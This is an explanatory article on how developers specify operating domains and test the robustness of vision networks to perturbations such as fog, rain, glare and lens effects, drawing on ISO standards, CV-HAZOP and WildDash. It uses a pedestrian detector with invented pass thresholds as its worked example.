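# Robustness of neural networks to the perturbations of their intended operating domain

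## The operating domain and the perturbations within it

A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers usually judge a network by its performance on further examples of the same sort. Many networks do very well on these, but some of them do badly in use because fog, glare, a noisy microphone or careless typing has altered the input. Such an alteration is called a perturbation. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance under perturbations, and the operating domain is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to work.

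A self-driving vehicle in a city might use a camera facing forward through the windscreen and a network that marks the pedestrians in every frame. The developer intends the vehicle to drive by day, including in rain and in fog with visibility of at least 200 m. Night and thicker fog are outside the operating domain. Even within these limits, the camera will deliver frames with drops on the glass, low sun on wet asphalt, and pedestrians faded to pale grey. These are operational perturbations, which occur in the operating domain without anyone trying to make the network fail.

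### Domains and their limits

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 2 of their standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". An attribute is a property that people or instruments can measure or sort into kinds, such as visibility in metres or the type of road. One example in the standard is a face-capture system that needs faces at least 40 pixels high and wide, typically with more than 70% of the face in view.

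A domain is described by attributes because its possible inputs are too numerous to list. A colour image with n pixels and 8 bits per colour channel can take at most 256³ⁿ values, which for a one-megapixel camera is a number with over seven million digits. Nearly all of those images are coloured static that no street will ever produce. A handful of attributes with limits picks out the relevant ones. Developers can also use attributes to make new test cases, as ISO/IEC points out, because changing one attribute of an existing input within its limits produces another input in the domain. For example, a clear frame from the city camera can be changed into a frame at 300 m visibility.

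Engineers call that operation perturbing an input, although the list of terms in the 2023 standard has no entry for "perturbation". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group drawn largely from the aviation, rail and car industries, comes closer to a definition. It describes perturbations as alterations of numerical quantities that may induce erroneous values. Some are natural, such as sensor noise, while others come from a failing part or from someone who wants to fool the network. For testing, a perturbation of the input must also leave the correct answer the same or change it in a known way, because otherwise nobody could mark the network's answer right or wrong.

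It can be unclear whether a perturbation has changed the correct answer. A pedestrian 300 m away in fog with 200 m visibility is still on the street, so in one sense the correct answer has not changed, but no camera of this kind could find him. The developer therefore has to state the distance within which the network must find people, because the fog limit alone does not determine what counts as a miss.

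For automated vehicles, engineers call the formal statement of the operating domain the operational design domain, or ODD. The term grew out of work by SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The first version of its scheme, issued in 2014, used the phrase "driving mode", which the SAE committee later advised against because it was imprecise and left out many of the relevant conditions. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. These conditions include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. One of the examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military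 base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

A feature has only one ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. A vehicle in light fog at midnight is outside the example ODD because it is dark, even though visibility is good. A higher level of automation does not by itself mean a harder task. SAE International notes that driverless airport shuttles have run for decades at Level 4 because their track is enclosed and little can disturb them, while a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather is a much greater technical challenge. For the same reason, calling a network robust is not very informative without specifying its domain. Guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems recommends considering further restrictions on the domain if the developer cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the conditions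 already defined. For example, raising the minimum visibility in fog to 400 m could make the pedestrian detector acceptable without any change to the network.

Lawmakers also use the concept. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined the ODD in almost the same words. Its original text listed fog, rain, shadows and sunlight as examples of "operational disturbances", which can be hazardous even when no part of the vehicle is faulty. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft international regulation on automated driving systems. It will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. The accompanying guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, covers operational design domains, among other subjects. Engineers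 also use the term for ships, trains and farm robots.

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets out a format for writing an ODD. Under its rules, an ODD that names a broad attribute includes everything in that category. If the system can handle only light rain, the ODD has to state that limit, for instance less than 2.5 mm per hour. The developer of the pedestrian detector gave a limit for fog but none for rain, so "in rain" includes the cloudburst.

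ISO also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in the place where the vehicle will run. The city in the example may have several winter mornings with visibility of 80 m. These mornings are in the target operational domain but outside the ODD. On each of them, the vehicle must recognise that it has reached a limit and do something safe, such as stopping. ISO says that in practice no ODD will cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so it asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it.

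### Inside the domain, outside it, and adversarial

People often use "robust" to mean three things at once: coping with perturbations inside the domain, coping with conditions outside it, and resisting deliberate attack. ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), Part 3 of the robustness series, distinguishes the first two with the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Distant background voices, a poor microphone, a corrupted audio file and rare words, including technical terms borrowed from English, are all inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the system on Austrian speakers can still be worthwhile because it shows users what to expect if they use it in Austria, but it does not make the product a recogniser for Austrian German.

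The limit of the operating domain also separates lighter fog from thicker fog. If the pedestrian detector misses people at 300 m visibility, which is inside the domain, it has a defect, because the developer undertook that it would work there. If it misses them at 80 m, which is outside, the fault may lie elsewhere, perhaps in whatever should have stopped the vehicle driving before the fog became so thick. A test report that pools the two results is of little use for finding what to fix.

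The draft's term for inputs outside the domain, "out-of-distribution" (OOD), also covers familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions, even though these are still inside the domain. ISO/IEC gives the example of a recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% men. All of those speakers are inside the domain, although the proportions have changed. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use. A shift can take the system out of its domain, as nightfall would, or leave it well inside, as a foggier winter than the one in the training data would.

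It is clearer to distinguish the operating domain, which is a set of written limits, from the contents of the training dataset. Suppose the developer recorded all the training data between May and August, so that it contains no fog at 300 m visibility, even though the operating domain includes such fog. This case is worse than fog at 80 m, which is outside the domain, because the developer made a promise about the former and not the latter.

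An adversarial perturbation is one that a person or an algorithm searched for because it makes the network fail. It is typically a slight change to many pixels that a person would not notice. The draft counts resistance to such inputs as part of in-domain robustness, which follows from describing domains by attributes. A frame with faintly altered pixels still shows a city street by day in acceptable visibility, and no limit in the ODD excludes it.

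What sets the adversarial case apart is how the perturbation comes about, and this changes the test. Delseny and colleagues give a standard formulation for small changes around a single input. A network is robust at an input x if it gives the same output for every x′ with

‖x − x′‖ < δ,

where δ is a small distance that the tester has chosen. The important word is "every". One bad x′ is enough to break the property, no matter how unlikely it is that a camera would ever produce it. With rain and fog the natural question is how often the network fails and how badly, given the weather the vehicle will really meet.

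The perturbations also differ in pattern. Fog changes most of the pixels in a frame, many of them by a large amount, in a pattern that depends on the distance to each object, whereas an attacker can choose any pattern within a small δ. Under these definitions, a network could have an adversarial neighbour for every frame and still find all the pedestrians in rain, and a network hardened against tiny pixel changes could still fail in fog. A result on one kind of perturbation is therefore weak evidence about the other unless an experiment shows a link. The choice of δ also needs care because, as Delseny and colleagues stress, "small" depends on the measure of similarity the analyst picks, and good measures are hard to design for inputs as large as images.

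### Stability and sensitivity

Maintaining performance can mean two things, depending on whether the correct output changes with the input. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same. One test in the 2025 draft randomly swaps neighbouring characters in a text, imitating typing errors, and checks whether the network's output stays the same, as it should. The pedestrian detector's output should likewise be stable when a drop of water lands on the windscreen, because the drop does not change who is in the street.

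Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the input changes. Sometimes the output should vary, but only within limits. ISO/IEC illustrates this with a program that rates the sentiment of a text. When a tester adds a positive phrase to the end, the program's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least fall by no more than a set threshold. The same requirement applies to pedestrian detection. If a pothole knocks a vehicle's camera slightly to one side, the box around each pedestrian should move across the frame by a matching amount.

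Stability alone is a poor goal. A network that answered "no pedestrian" for every frame would be perfectly stable in any weather. The 2023 standard guards against this by requiring prior knowledge of the expected output, which the developer may have already or may obtain by other means, such as simulation. It also allows the stability question in two forms. A developer may ask whether the variation stays under a given threshold, or how large a region of the domain is stable. The second form suits a project that has not yet fixed its limits, because the answer could help to set them. (Whether a property holds around one input or over all inputs is a further distinction, which matters mainly for mathematical proof.)

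### What accuracy on held-out data leaves out

Developers usually measure a network by its accuracy on examples held out from training. In the simplest procedure, they split one dataset in two, train the network on one part and test it on the other. The test shows whether the network has learned something more general than its training examples. But both parts come from the same collection, so if the collection has no fog, the score doesn't measure how well the network handles fog. The problem is worse with video, because a random split can put neighbouring frames from a single drive in both parts. The 2025 draft advises keeping the content of test sets independent in meaning from that of training sets, as far as is practical.

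Suppose that the collection does contain some fog. The accuracy score is then an average, and an average can look healthy while one condition goes very badly. If condition c makes up a share p(c) of the cases and the network misses a fraction m(c) of pedestrians in it, the overall miss rate is

M = Σ p(c) · m(c).

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in fog, and a network misses 1% of those in clear air and half of those in fog. It misses 99 + 50 = 149 pedestrians, or about 1.5%. In a city where a fifth of the pedestrians are in fog, the same network would miss 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8% of them. The network and its behaviour in fog are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the change in p(c).

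This is why Delseny and colleagues hold that average performance over a dataset is "definitely not a sufficient criterion" for judging a system safe or reliable. ISO/IEC similarly says that stability must hold over a domain, not just over a set of examples such as the training or validation data. Scoring each condition separately would reveal the fog problem in the invented test set, but 100 pedestrians give only a rough estimate, and conditions that nobody recorded cannot be scored separately. An ordinary held-out set also doesn't contain the same scene with and without rain, so a tester who finds more misses in wet frames cannot be sure that the rain itself caused them, because streets may also be busier or darker when it rains.

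The developer of the pedestrian detector therefore needs tests that deliberately vary the conditions, and has to choose them early, probably before any vehicle has driven through a winter with the camera. Drops on the lens are an obvious candidate, but spray from a bus, a fogged windscreen and low November sun are also inside the domain, and no budget covers every combination at every strength. The developer has to decide which perturbations to test, and needs to know whether these early results, from recorded or artificially altered frames, predict how the network will behave in use.

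## Deriving a list of perturbations from a description of the domain

A developer can do much of the work of choosing perturbations before training any network, because the written limits of the operating domain imply a lot about the camera's images. If a vehicle drives in rain, for example, some images will be affected by water on the windscreen. The hard part is being systematic. A team that lists whatever comes to mind will include rain and fog, but may well forget the lamps in an underpass that flicker 50 times a second.

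### Thresholds before results

The draft on statistical methods from ISO/IEC gives an order of work. It starts at inception, when the system is still a plan. The developer specifies the perturbations that the system must withstand and describes each one formally: its type, how it varies, how intense it can become, and why it is on the list. For the pedestrian detector, the single word "fog" would not be enough. A usable entry would describe a veil that hides distant people more than near ones, at any visibility from 200 m upwards, and would give the ODD's own limit as the reason for stopping at 200 m. (Where the ODD has no such limit, the numbers have to come from measurements.)

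The developer also sets pass thresholds at this stage. If the developer cannot set one yet, the draft allows a delay until development, when a first version of the network provides a baseline. Either way, the threshold must be set before the assessment, because a team that has just measured a miss rate of 6% in rain, three weeks before release, will be tempted to justify a threshold of 7%.

During development, the developer describes the data, including the range of each attribute, its expected distribution, missing values and noise. This description would reveal, for example, that a training set contains no fog. Once the network is built, testers measure the drop in performance under each perturbation separately, whenever they can, to identify which one caused it. They then test meaningful combinations, because fog may reduce a pedestrian's contrast to a level at which the network can barely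 detect the pedestrian, and a water drop on the glass may then prevent detection.

The thresholds still apply after the first round of tests. A network moved onto a vehicle's own hardware may run at lower numerical precision, which may change its outputs, so ISO/IEC asks testers to check that the network still meets the thresholds. Once the system is in use, testers repeat the assessment on newly collected data, more often where the risk is higher.

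A developer can derive the list top-down or bottom-up. The top-down route starts from the intended domain and divides it, for example into weather, lighting and road conditions, until each part suggests particular perturbations. The bottom-up route starts from failures. For example, engineers may find from field data that the network keeps missing people in a circumstance nobody had named, and add a category for it. The draft recommends the top-down route at inception, before the new system has any failures to study. Records from an older system may still be useful, so the draft also recommends a final robustness assessment when a network goes out of service.

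The draft sets no numerical thresholds for any application. The developer has to decide what each threshold measures and justify its value from the task, the domain and accepted good practice. Suppose that testers alter 1,000 frames with one pedestrian in each. The network misses 20 of these people in the original frames and 40 in the altered ones, a drop of two percentage points. If it lost 35 people it had found before and found 15 it had missed, its answer changed in 50 frames, or 5%. With a threshold of 3%, the network passes if the threshold applies to the drop in performance and fails if it applies to the share of changed answers. The draft allows both measures. Counting changed answers is practical early in a project because nobody has to label the frames first.

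All of this comes from a draft standard, so the details may change. Serbia's standards body, in its copy of the ISO record, gives 28 April 2026 as the closing date for voting on the draft, and ISO's own page still lists the draft at that stage. The draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2026), and then a confirmation vote on a final text.

### From attributes to things that go wrong

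A developer needs a scheme for dividing the domain. For road vehicles, ISO's standard for writing an operational design domain (ODD) provides one with three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include rainfall, snowfall, wind, particulates and illumination. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. A developer can ask how each item could affect a camera frame. Rainfall produces streaks in the air and a dark, shiny road. Road surfaces can have potholes, which jolt the camera. Temporary structures include roadworks, where a barrier can hide a pedestrian from the waist down.

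ISO treats this analysis of the ODD as one of the first steps in verification because it yields the scenarios to test, but the standard does not cover basic test procedures for the attributes. Its main headings describe the street, the weather and the traffic, but not the camera's lens, its image sensor or the glass in front of them. An informative annex covers conditions inside the vehicle, but a developer who worked only from the main headings could easily produce a list that omits sensor noise and dirt.

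Chemical engineers have long used a method that is better at finding such omissions, the hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). They take a part of a plant, say a pipe, and one of its parameters, say flow. They then apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask what each would mean and what it would lead to. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies the method to computer vision, replacing the plant with a model of how information travels from a scene to a result. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and meets one or more objects. Optics and electronics turn it into data, which an algorithm interprets. The model has seven locations, including one for interactions between objects, and 52 parameters in total.

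Applying seventeen guide words to 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked through them for a year and produced 947 distinct entries. Some combinations mean nothing (an electronic exposure setting cannot be "remote"), while others mean several things. In the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "more" applied to the number of light sources leads to an overexposed image, but also to a scene with too few shadows, which can confuse an algorithm that relies on them. The tedious process is worthwhile because it finds effects like the missing shadows, which are harder to think of than overexposure.

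For the pedestrian detector, the developer might consider the air between the camera and the street, with transparency as the parameter. Applying "less" to transparency gives ordinary fog. Applying "spatially aperiodic", meaning irregular from place to place, gives a bank of fog drifting over a junction, so that a person is clear from the waist up and obscured below. A test that adds uniform fog to the whole image would not show how the network handles that person. Each entry in the checklist also separates a consequence from a hazard. For example, reflections between lenses can have the consequence of putting a ghostly outline of the aperture into the image. This may do no harm, but the hazard is that an algorithm mistakes the outline for an object.

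Chambers (2025), in slides from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that do not necessarily represent its policy, objects that HAZOP and similar methods were made for conventional, deterministic systems and miss risks particular to AI, such as dependence on training data. Chambers proposes adapting them. The criticism also applies to a checklist built on the physics of light, even one with a location for the algorithm, because it can lead a developer to consider fog but will not reveal that the training set contains no examples of it.

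### How well a checklist finds the difficult cases

Zendel and his co-authors tested the checklist on stereo vision, in which an algorithm works out distances by matching points between two images taken side by side. Six experts judged 552 of the 947 entries irrelevant to the task and 106 impossible to decide from existing images, which left 289. They looked for those 289 hazards in three datasets that researchers commonly used to rank stereo algorithms. KITTI, a set of street scenes from a moving car, contained 76 of them, while two sets of indoor scenes contained 57 and 34. Most of the hazards they found were too much light, too little light, surfaces without texture, or one object hiding another. Many effects of the medium were missing from all three datasets, although the task definition included fog, rain and snow.

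The experts outlined the hazardous areas they found, and Zendel and colleagues compared the error rates of six algorithms inside the outlines with those over whole images. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher inside the outlines, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Error rates in randomly placed boxes of the same size were about the same as over the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. For KITTI, though, reference distances existed for only 37% of the outlined pixels, and the results were erratic. The algorithms were also conventional matching methods, not neural networks. The experiment shows that the areas people marked from written descriptions were harder for the software, but it cannot show how much the checklist contributed beyond the experts' own judgment, because no second group of experts marked difficult areas without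 it.

The remaining 213 hazards missing from KITTI are more useful to a developer, because each entry is an informal specification for a test that does not exist yet. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) used the list this way to build *WildDash*, a dataset for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, person or car. They removed entries that made no sense for a single image from a forward-facing camera, including most effects of timing, and reworded the rest for the task. Then they searched dashcam videos from around the world for frames that contained the hazards.

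They could not find enough frames to test every entry by itself, and they could not always tell which entry a frame belonged to, since a blurred image may come from motion or from an out-of-focus lens. So they merged the entries into ten groups by their effect on the image, among them blur, overexposure, particles (fog, rain and snow together) and windscreen (smudges, raindrops and reflections). The benchmark had 141 ordinary test frames, each rated none, low or high for every group. Because of the merging, a developer who learns that a network is weak on "particles" still doesn't know whether to work on fog or on snow.

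The benchmark's main score is the intersection over union, or IoU: the area that both the network and a human annotator assign to a class, divided by the area that at least one of them assigns to it. WildDash then calculates the impact of each hazard from a network's scores s on the three groups of frames:

impact = min(s_low, s_high) / max(s_none, s_low) − 1.

A network that scores 50 on frames without the hazard, 45 on mild cases and 30 on severe ones has an impact of 30/50 − 1, or −40%. For three networks on the benchmark's results page, windscreen effects had impacts between −33% and −39%, and particles between −22% and −42%. Overexposure did less damage, with impacts from −7% to −15%. If the pedestrian detector behaves at all like these networks, water on the glass belongs near the top of the list, and a list based on the main headings of the ODD standard would not have placed it there.

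The impact percentages can never be above zero, because s_low appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and chance differences between small groups of frames are enough to make them negative. The groups also contain different streets, which may account for part of an impact. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) later added calculations of statistical significance, which address the chance differences but not the different streets.

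A developer who adds a second kind of sensor can remove an entry from the list only if that sensor copes with the condition. Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, did the same kind of analysis for LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. They found that it shares many risk factors with cameras, such as transparent surfaces, because the two work on overlapping principles.

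### Turning the list into requirements

A list of hazards becomes useful for accepting or rejecting a network when each entry has a number attached. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, did this for a driverless regional train, using a network that marks the pixels belonging to the track ahead. They excluded deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis had judged them negligibly likely, and they required experts in safety, AI and railways to approve that argument. They took six conditions from the train's ODD and system specifications: sensor noise, adverse lighting, adverse weather, partly hidden objects, geometrical changes to the image, and dust, drops or defects on the lens.

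For each condition i, testers create a dataset Dᵢ, usually by altering real images, since real examples of every condition are scarce. The requirement is then

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i,

where PI is a performance indicator, such as the mean IoU, and vᵢ is a threshold that the developer fixes in advance from the likelihood and severity of the condition. A network therefore cannot use good results on clear days to make up for fog.

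Schnitzer and colleagues offer the train as an illustration. They give no threshold values, leave the choice of thresholds to further research, and report no test of the network. They also warn that a firm threshold for one component can create false confidence about the whole train, so they want the same mix of experts to judge what a pass means. This warning is serious because a mean IoU of 0.9 might describe a track mask that is slightly ragged at the edges everywhere, or one that is perfect except for a missing stretch where a person is standing.

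For cars, engineers link perturbations to harm using the concept of a triggering condition from ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on hazards that can arise even when no part of a vehicle has broken. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that exposes an existing weakness in the system, setting off a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Low sun on wet asphalt is a perturbation however the network responds to it. It becomes a triggering condition if the camera saturates, the network misses a pedestrian on a crossing, and the vehicle fails to brake. Tracing how each perturbation on the list affects the vehicle's behaviour shows which ones need strict thresholds. Engineers can also start from a known weakness. If they know that the camera saturates easily, they can look for everything in the domain that might saturate it, including a white van in the sun.

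The table below does this for the pedestrian detector. For this example, we assume that the developer now requires the network to find people up to 40 m away and limits the domain to rain of at most 10 mm per hour, two matters left open earlier. All the thresholds are invented. Unless a row gives another measure, the percentage is the share of pedestrians within 40 m whom the network may miss, counted frame by frame.

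| Attribute | Physical cause | Effect on the image | Perturbation to apply | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility, at least 200 m | Water droplets scatter light | People fade towards grey with distance | Haze that thickens with distance, in even layers and in patches | 2% |
| Rainfall, up to 10 mm per hour | Drops fall in front of the camera | Pale streaks and lower contrast | Streaks at several angles, with reduced contrast | 2% |
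| Rainfall, with the camera behind glass | Drops sit on the windscreen | Small areas blur and bend | Simulated drops of different sizes, some directly over a person | 4% |
| Illumination, low sun by day | Direct and reflected sunlight reaches the lens | White areas and flare | Glare around the sun and along the road | 2% |
| Illumination, beneath a bridge by day | Little light reaches the sensor | Dark, grainy areas | Lower brightness with added sensor noise | 2% |
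| Road surface, potholes allowed | A jolt turns the camera | The whole scene shifts and tilts | A small shift and rotation of the frame | Box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the correspondingly moved reference box in 98% of cases |
| Other road users, parked cars allowed | A car stands in front of a person | Only the upper body is visible | A car pasted over the person's legs | 5% of people who are at least half visible |
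| Rainfall and low sun together | Drops on the glass catch the sun | Bright spots spread over the frame | Drops and glare in the same frame | 4% |

Rain has two rows because streaks in the air and drops on the glass affect different parts of a frame and need different tests. The threshold for drops is looser than the one for low sun because a wiper clears the glass within a second or so, which gives the network another chance to detect the same pedestrian. Glare may last for the length of a street, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss him in the next. The developer would have to confirm this reasoning with video, since a single frame does not show how long a perturbation lasts. If drops return faster than the wiper removes them, the 4% threshold is too loose.

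The row for potholes tests sensitivity. The threshold for half-hidden people also needs a written rule for what counts as "half visible". Without one, two annotators will disagree about which misses count, and whether the network meets the threshold will depend partly on the annotator.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The table is incomplete. It omits, for example, a child in a dinosaur costume, who is still a pedestrian, and steam rising from a manhole on a cold day. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) raises this general problem and offers, as a starting point, long lists of what a developer of self-driving vehicles should consider, from terrain and weather to local rules, unusual objects, manoeuvres and faults. Combinations of these conditions add many more cases. Every new kind of object can appear in every kind of weather, and even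 the 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision form 41,616 pairs.

The history of CV-HAZOP supports the objection. The checklist was presented in 2015 as not final, and *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) put the number of entries at about 1,500. Murschitz may have counted differently, but light and lenses had not changed since 2015, so any real additions were hazards that the first year of work had missed. Because a checklist can miss hazards, a dataset that covers every entry still covers an unknown share of the domain.

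Schnitzer and colleagues find it difficult to claim that their list of six conditions is complete, so they require a further analysis to search for unknown conditions that could degrade performance. The network must reach a set threshold on the examples this search produces. Their goal is to show that the network has no unknown weaknesses, but no dataset can establish that, because it contains only examples that a person or a search program has found. Passing would be good evidence that the search found few weaknesses in the areas it covered.

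A list should probably be judged by whether the risk it leaves is acceptable, not by whether it is complete. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and its goal is to make the unknown hazardous ones rare enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Bottom-up additions to the list are the most direct way to make them rarer. Zendel and colleagues planned to extend CV-HAZOP with lessons from tests and from systems in operation, and the ISO/IEC draft calls for new thresholds whenever new risks emerge during development. The drawback is that the network has to fail before anyone can write the entry, which does little harm if it happens on a recorded frame but may injure somebody if it happens in traffic.

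Restricting the domain, for instance to visibility of at least 400 m, removes many unlisted conditions along with the listed ones, including unlisted effects of thick fog on headlights. This helps only with conditions that the ODD can express as limits and that the vehicle can recognise. A visibility limit does not exclude grease on the windscreen, for example.

A system may also need to detect when it has left its domain. ISO/IEC accepts that a system can be robust through organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator, in which case the assessment can test whether the system detects the condition that should prompt the handover. For a related purpose, WildDash includes 15 frames for which a good network should mark its output as invalid, including an upside-down street, an aquarium and a close-up of a white wall. These frames are easy to tell apart from traffic, however,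 and the draft likewise describes detection performance in terms of inputs completely outside the system's data distribution.

A wet leaf on the windscreen is a harder case because every attribute of the operational design domain (ODD) can stay within its limits. It is daytime, the visibility is good, the rain is light, and most of the frame shows an ordinary street. A monitor that checks the ODD therefore raises no alarm, and a detector of unusual images may not flag such a small dark patch. The vehicle is still inside its ODD, so it should detect a pedestrian partly hidden by the leaf. If the checklist has no entry for objects stuck to the glass, the developer may first discover the problem during a drive.

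## Setting how strong and how frequent each perturbation is

The table for the pedestrian detector lists haze, drops and glare, but not how much of each a tester should add to a frame. Almost any network will pass if the tester adds too little, and if they add too much, the network will fail on frames in which nobody could find the pedestrian. For fog, the developer can calculate the amount from the visibility limit in the ODD using simple physics. For most other entries, the developer has to measure the camera, the glass in front of it, or what people can still recognise. The developer also needs to know how often each condition occurs.

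### Simulating the camera

Image-editing libraries such as imgaug and albumentations can blur, rotate or darken a picture, but their settings describe the edit and not its cause. A tester who blurs a frame by three pixels cannot tell from that number whether the blur matches a lens that is slightly out of focus or one that has come loose.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source package from the software company Kitware, bases its perturbations on the properties of the camera. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* lists the quantities that a tester can vary, including focal length, aperture, pixel pitch (the distance between neighbouring pixels on the sensor) and quantum efficiency (how well the sensor converts photons into an electrical signal). For many effects, the toolkit uses a library called pyBSM. This library takes an aerial image with known camera settings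 and generates the image that a hypothetical camera would have taken, perhaps with a different focal length, from a different altitude or in different visibility.

The software first blurs the reference image with the combined effect of turbulent air, the lens and any vibration. Each of these spreads a point of light into a small patch, whose shape is called a point spread function. The software then models what the sensor does to the blurred image, including its resolution, noise and limited number of brightness levels, and finally applies compression. As pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* points out, a point spread function can only degrade the ideal image, so the reference image has to be at least as sharp as the one the tester wants. A developer who has only pictures from a poor lens cannot use them to measure how much a good lens would help.

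Suppose the pedestrian detector's camera has pixels 3 micrometres apart and a focal length of 6 mm. Each pixel then covers an angle of about 0.003/6 = 0.0005 radians, or 2 cm at 40 m, and a person 1.7 m tall at that distance fills 85 rows of pixels. With a 3 mm lens, which gives a wider view, the same person fills half as many. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Visual Focus Perturbations*, the width of the blur from poor focus is a multiple of the angle each pixel covers. Engineers can therefore photograph a test pattern with the real lens slightly out of focus, measure the angle over which the pattern's edges smear, and use the result as the setting.

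The toolkit treats some perturbations differently. For lens flare, it calls a function from albumentations, and for extreme light, it changes the brightness by a single factor. To make the low-sun row of the table realistic, the developer would need separate measurements, such as how far glare spreads across the frame at several sun heights.

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis tested an object detector on one drone photograph. On the clear image, the detector found 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle. They then added haze at 30 levels, from a factor of 0 to 2.7, and scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. The score fell almost linearly and reached zero at a factor of about 2.5. At a factor of about 1.0, the detector was already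 missing the small and distant objects.

The score compares the detector's output on each hazy image with its output on the clear one, so it measures stability and ignores any car the detector missed in the clear image. It is also unclear how the haze varied with distance. RichardWebster and Veenhuis explain that nearby objects stayed detectable in heavier haze because a depth map put the densest haze at the horizon, but their printed code sets only the haze factor. Without a depth map, the software treats the scene as flat. If that happened here, the nearby objects may have stayed detectable simply because they were larger.

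The main difficulty for the developer of the pedestrian detector is that the haze factor has no unit. A factor of 1.0 might correspond to 300 m visibility, which is inside the domain, or to 80 m, which is outside.

### From a visibility limit to a severity level

The standard model of fog in daylight treats the brightness of each pixel as a mixture:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the object, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The number β is the rate at which the fog removes light with distance. Meteorologists usually define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light remains, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and β ≈ 3/V.

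At the limit of 200 m, β is 0.015 per metre, so an object 50 m away keeps exp(−0.75), or 47%, of its contrast, and an object 100 m away keeps 22%. The developer requires the network to find people up to 40 m away, where 55% remains. For example, if a pedestrian's coat at 40 m has a brightness of 40 in clear air, the wall just behind him 120, and the fog 200, then the fog raises the coat to about 112 and the wall to about 156. The difference between them shrinks from 80 to 44, or 55% of its clear-air value, because the fog adds the same amount of brightness to both.

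The domain limit therefore sets the severity of the hardest fog test, so the developer doesn't need to invent a five-step scale from "light" to "severe". By the same formula, if the developer tightened the limit to a minimum visibility of 400 m, a person at 40 m would keep 74% of their contrast instead of 55%.

An older convention defines visibility by a remaining contrast of 2%, which makes β about 3.9/V and leaves only 46% of the contrast at 40 m, so the ODD should state which definition it uses. The formula applies to amounts of light, but ordinary image files store brightness on a compressed scale, so the tester has to convert the pixels before applying it and convert them back afterwards. The tester also needs a distance for every pixel. If a faulty depth map puts a person at 50 m instead of 40 m, the simulated fog is too thick. The formula, with a single β, applies only to even fog,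 so β has to vary from place to place to simulate the drifting bank that hides a person's legs.

There is no comparable formula for the number of raindrops on a windscreen. The ODD allows up to 10 mm of rain per hour, but the number of drops also depends on the vehicle's speed, the wiper and any water-repellent coating. The most direct solution is to drive in the rain with the camera running and count the drops. Their position matters too. When RichardWebster and Veenhuis added up to 275 simulated drops to the drone photograph, the score fell less smoothly than it had in haze, because a drop lowers the score more in some places than in others. They recommend repeating such tests with several random arrangements of drops.

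A single test at the limit can also mislead. NRTK advises testers to look for "performance cliffs", where a small change in a condition causes a sudden loss of performance. For example, the pedestrian detector could meet the requirement at 200 m visibility but miss most people at 190 m. A visibility sensor that reads 5% too high would then let the vehicle drive in fog where the detector fails. Testing a little beyond the limit would reveal this drop in performance.

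### What people can still recognise

Dirt on a lens and frost on a windscreen have no obvious unit of measurement, and few ODDs set limits for them. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes basing the range on human perception instead, so that an alteration that does not affect people's answers should not affect the network's either.

The strength setting of an image filter is a poor measure for this purpose, because brightening a dark picture makes a car easier to see while brightening a pale one makes it harder. Hu and colleagues instead use a measure of visual change,

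Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

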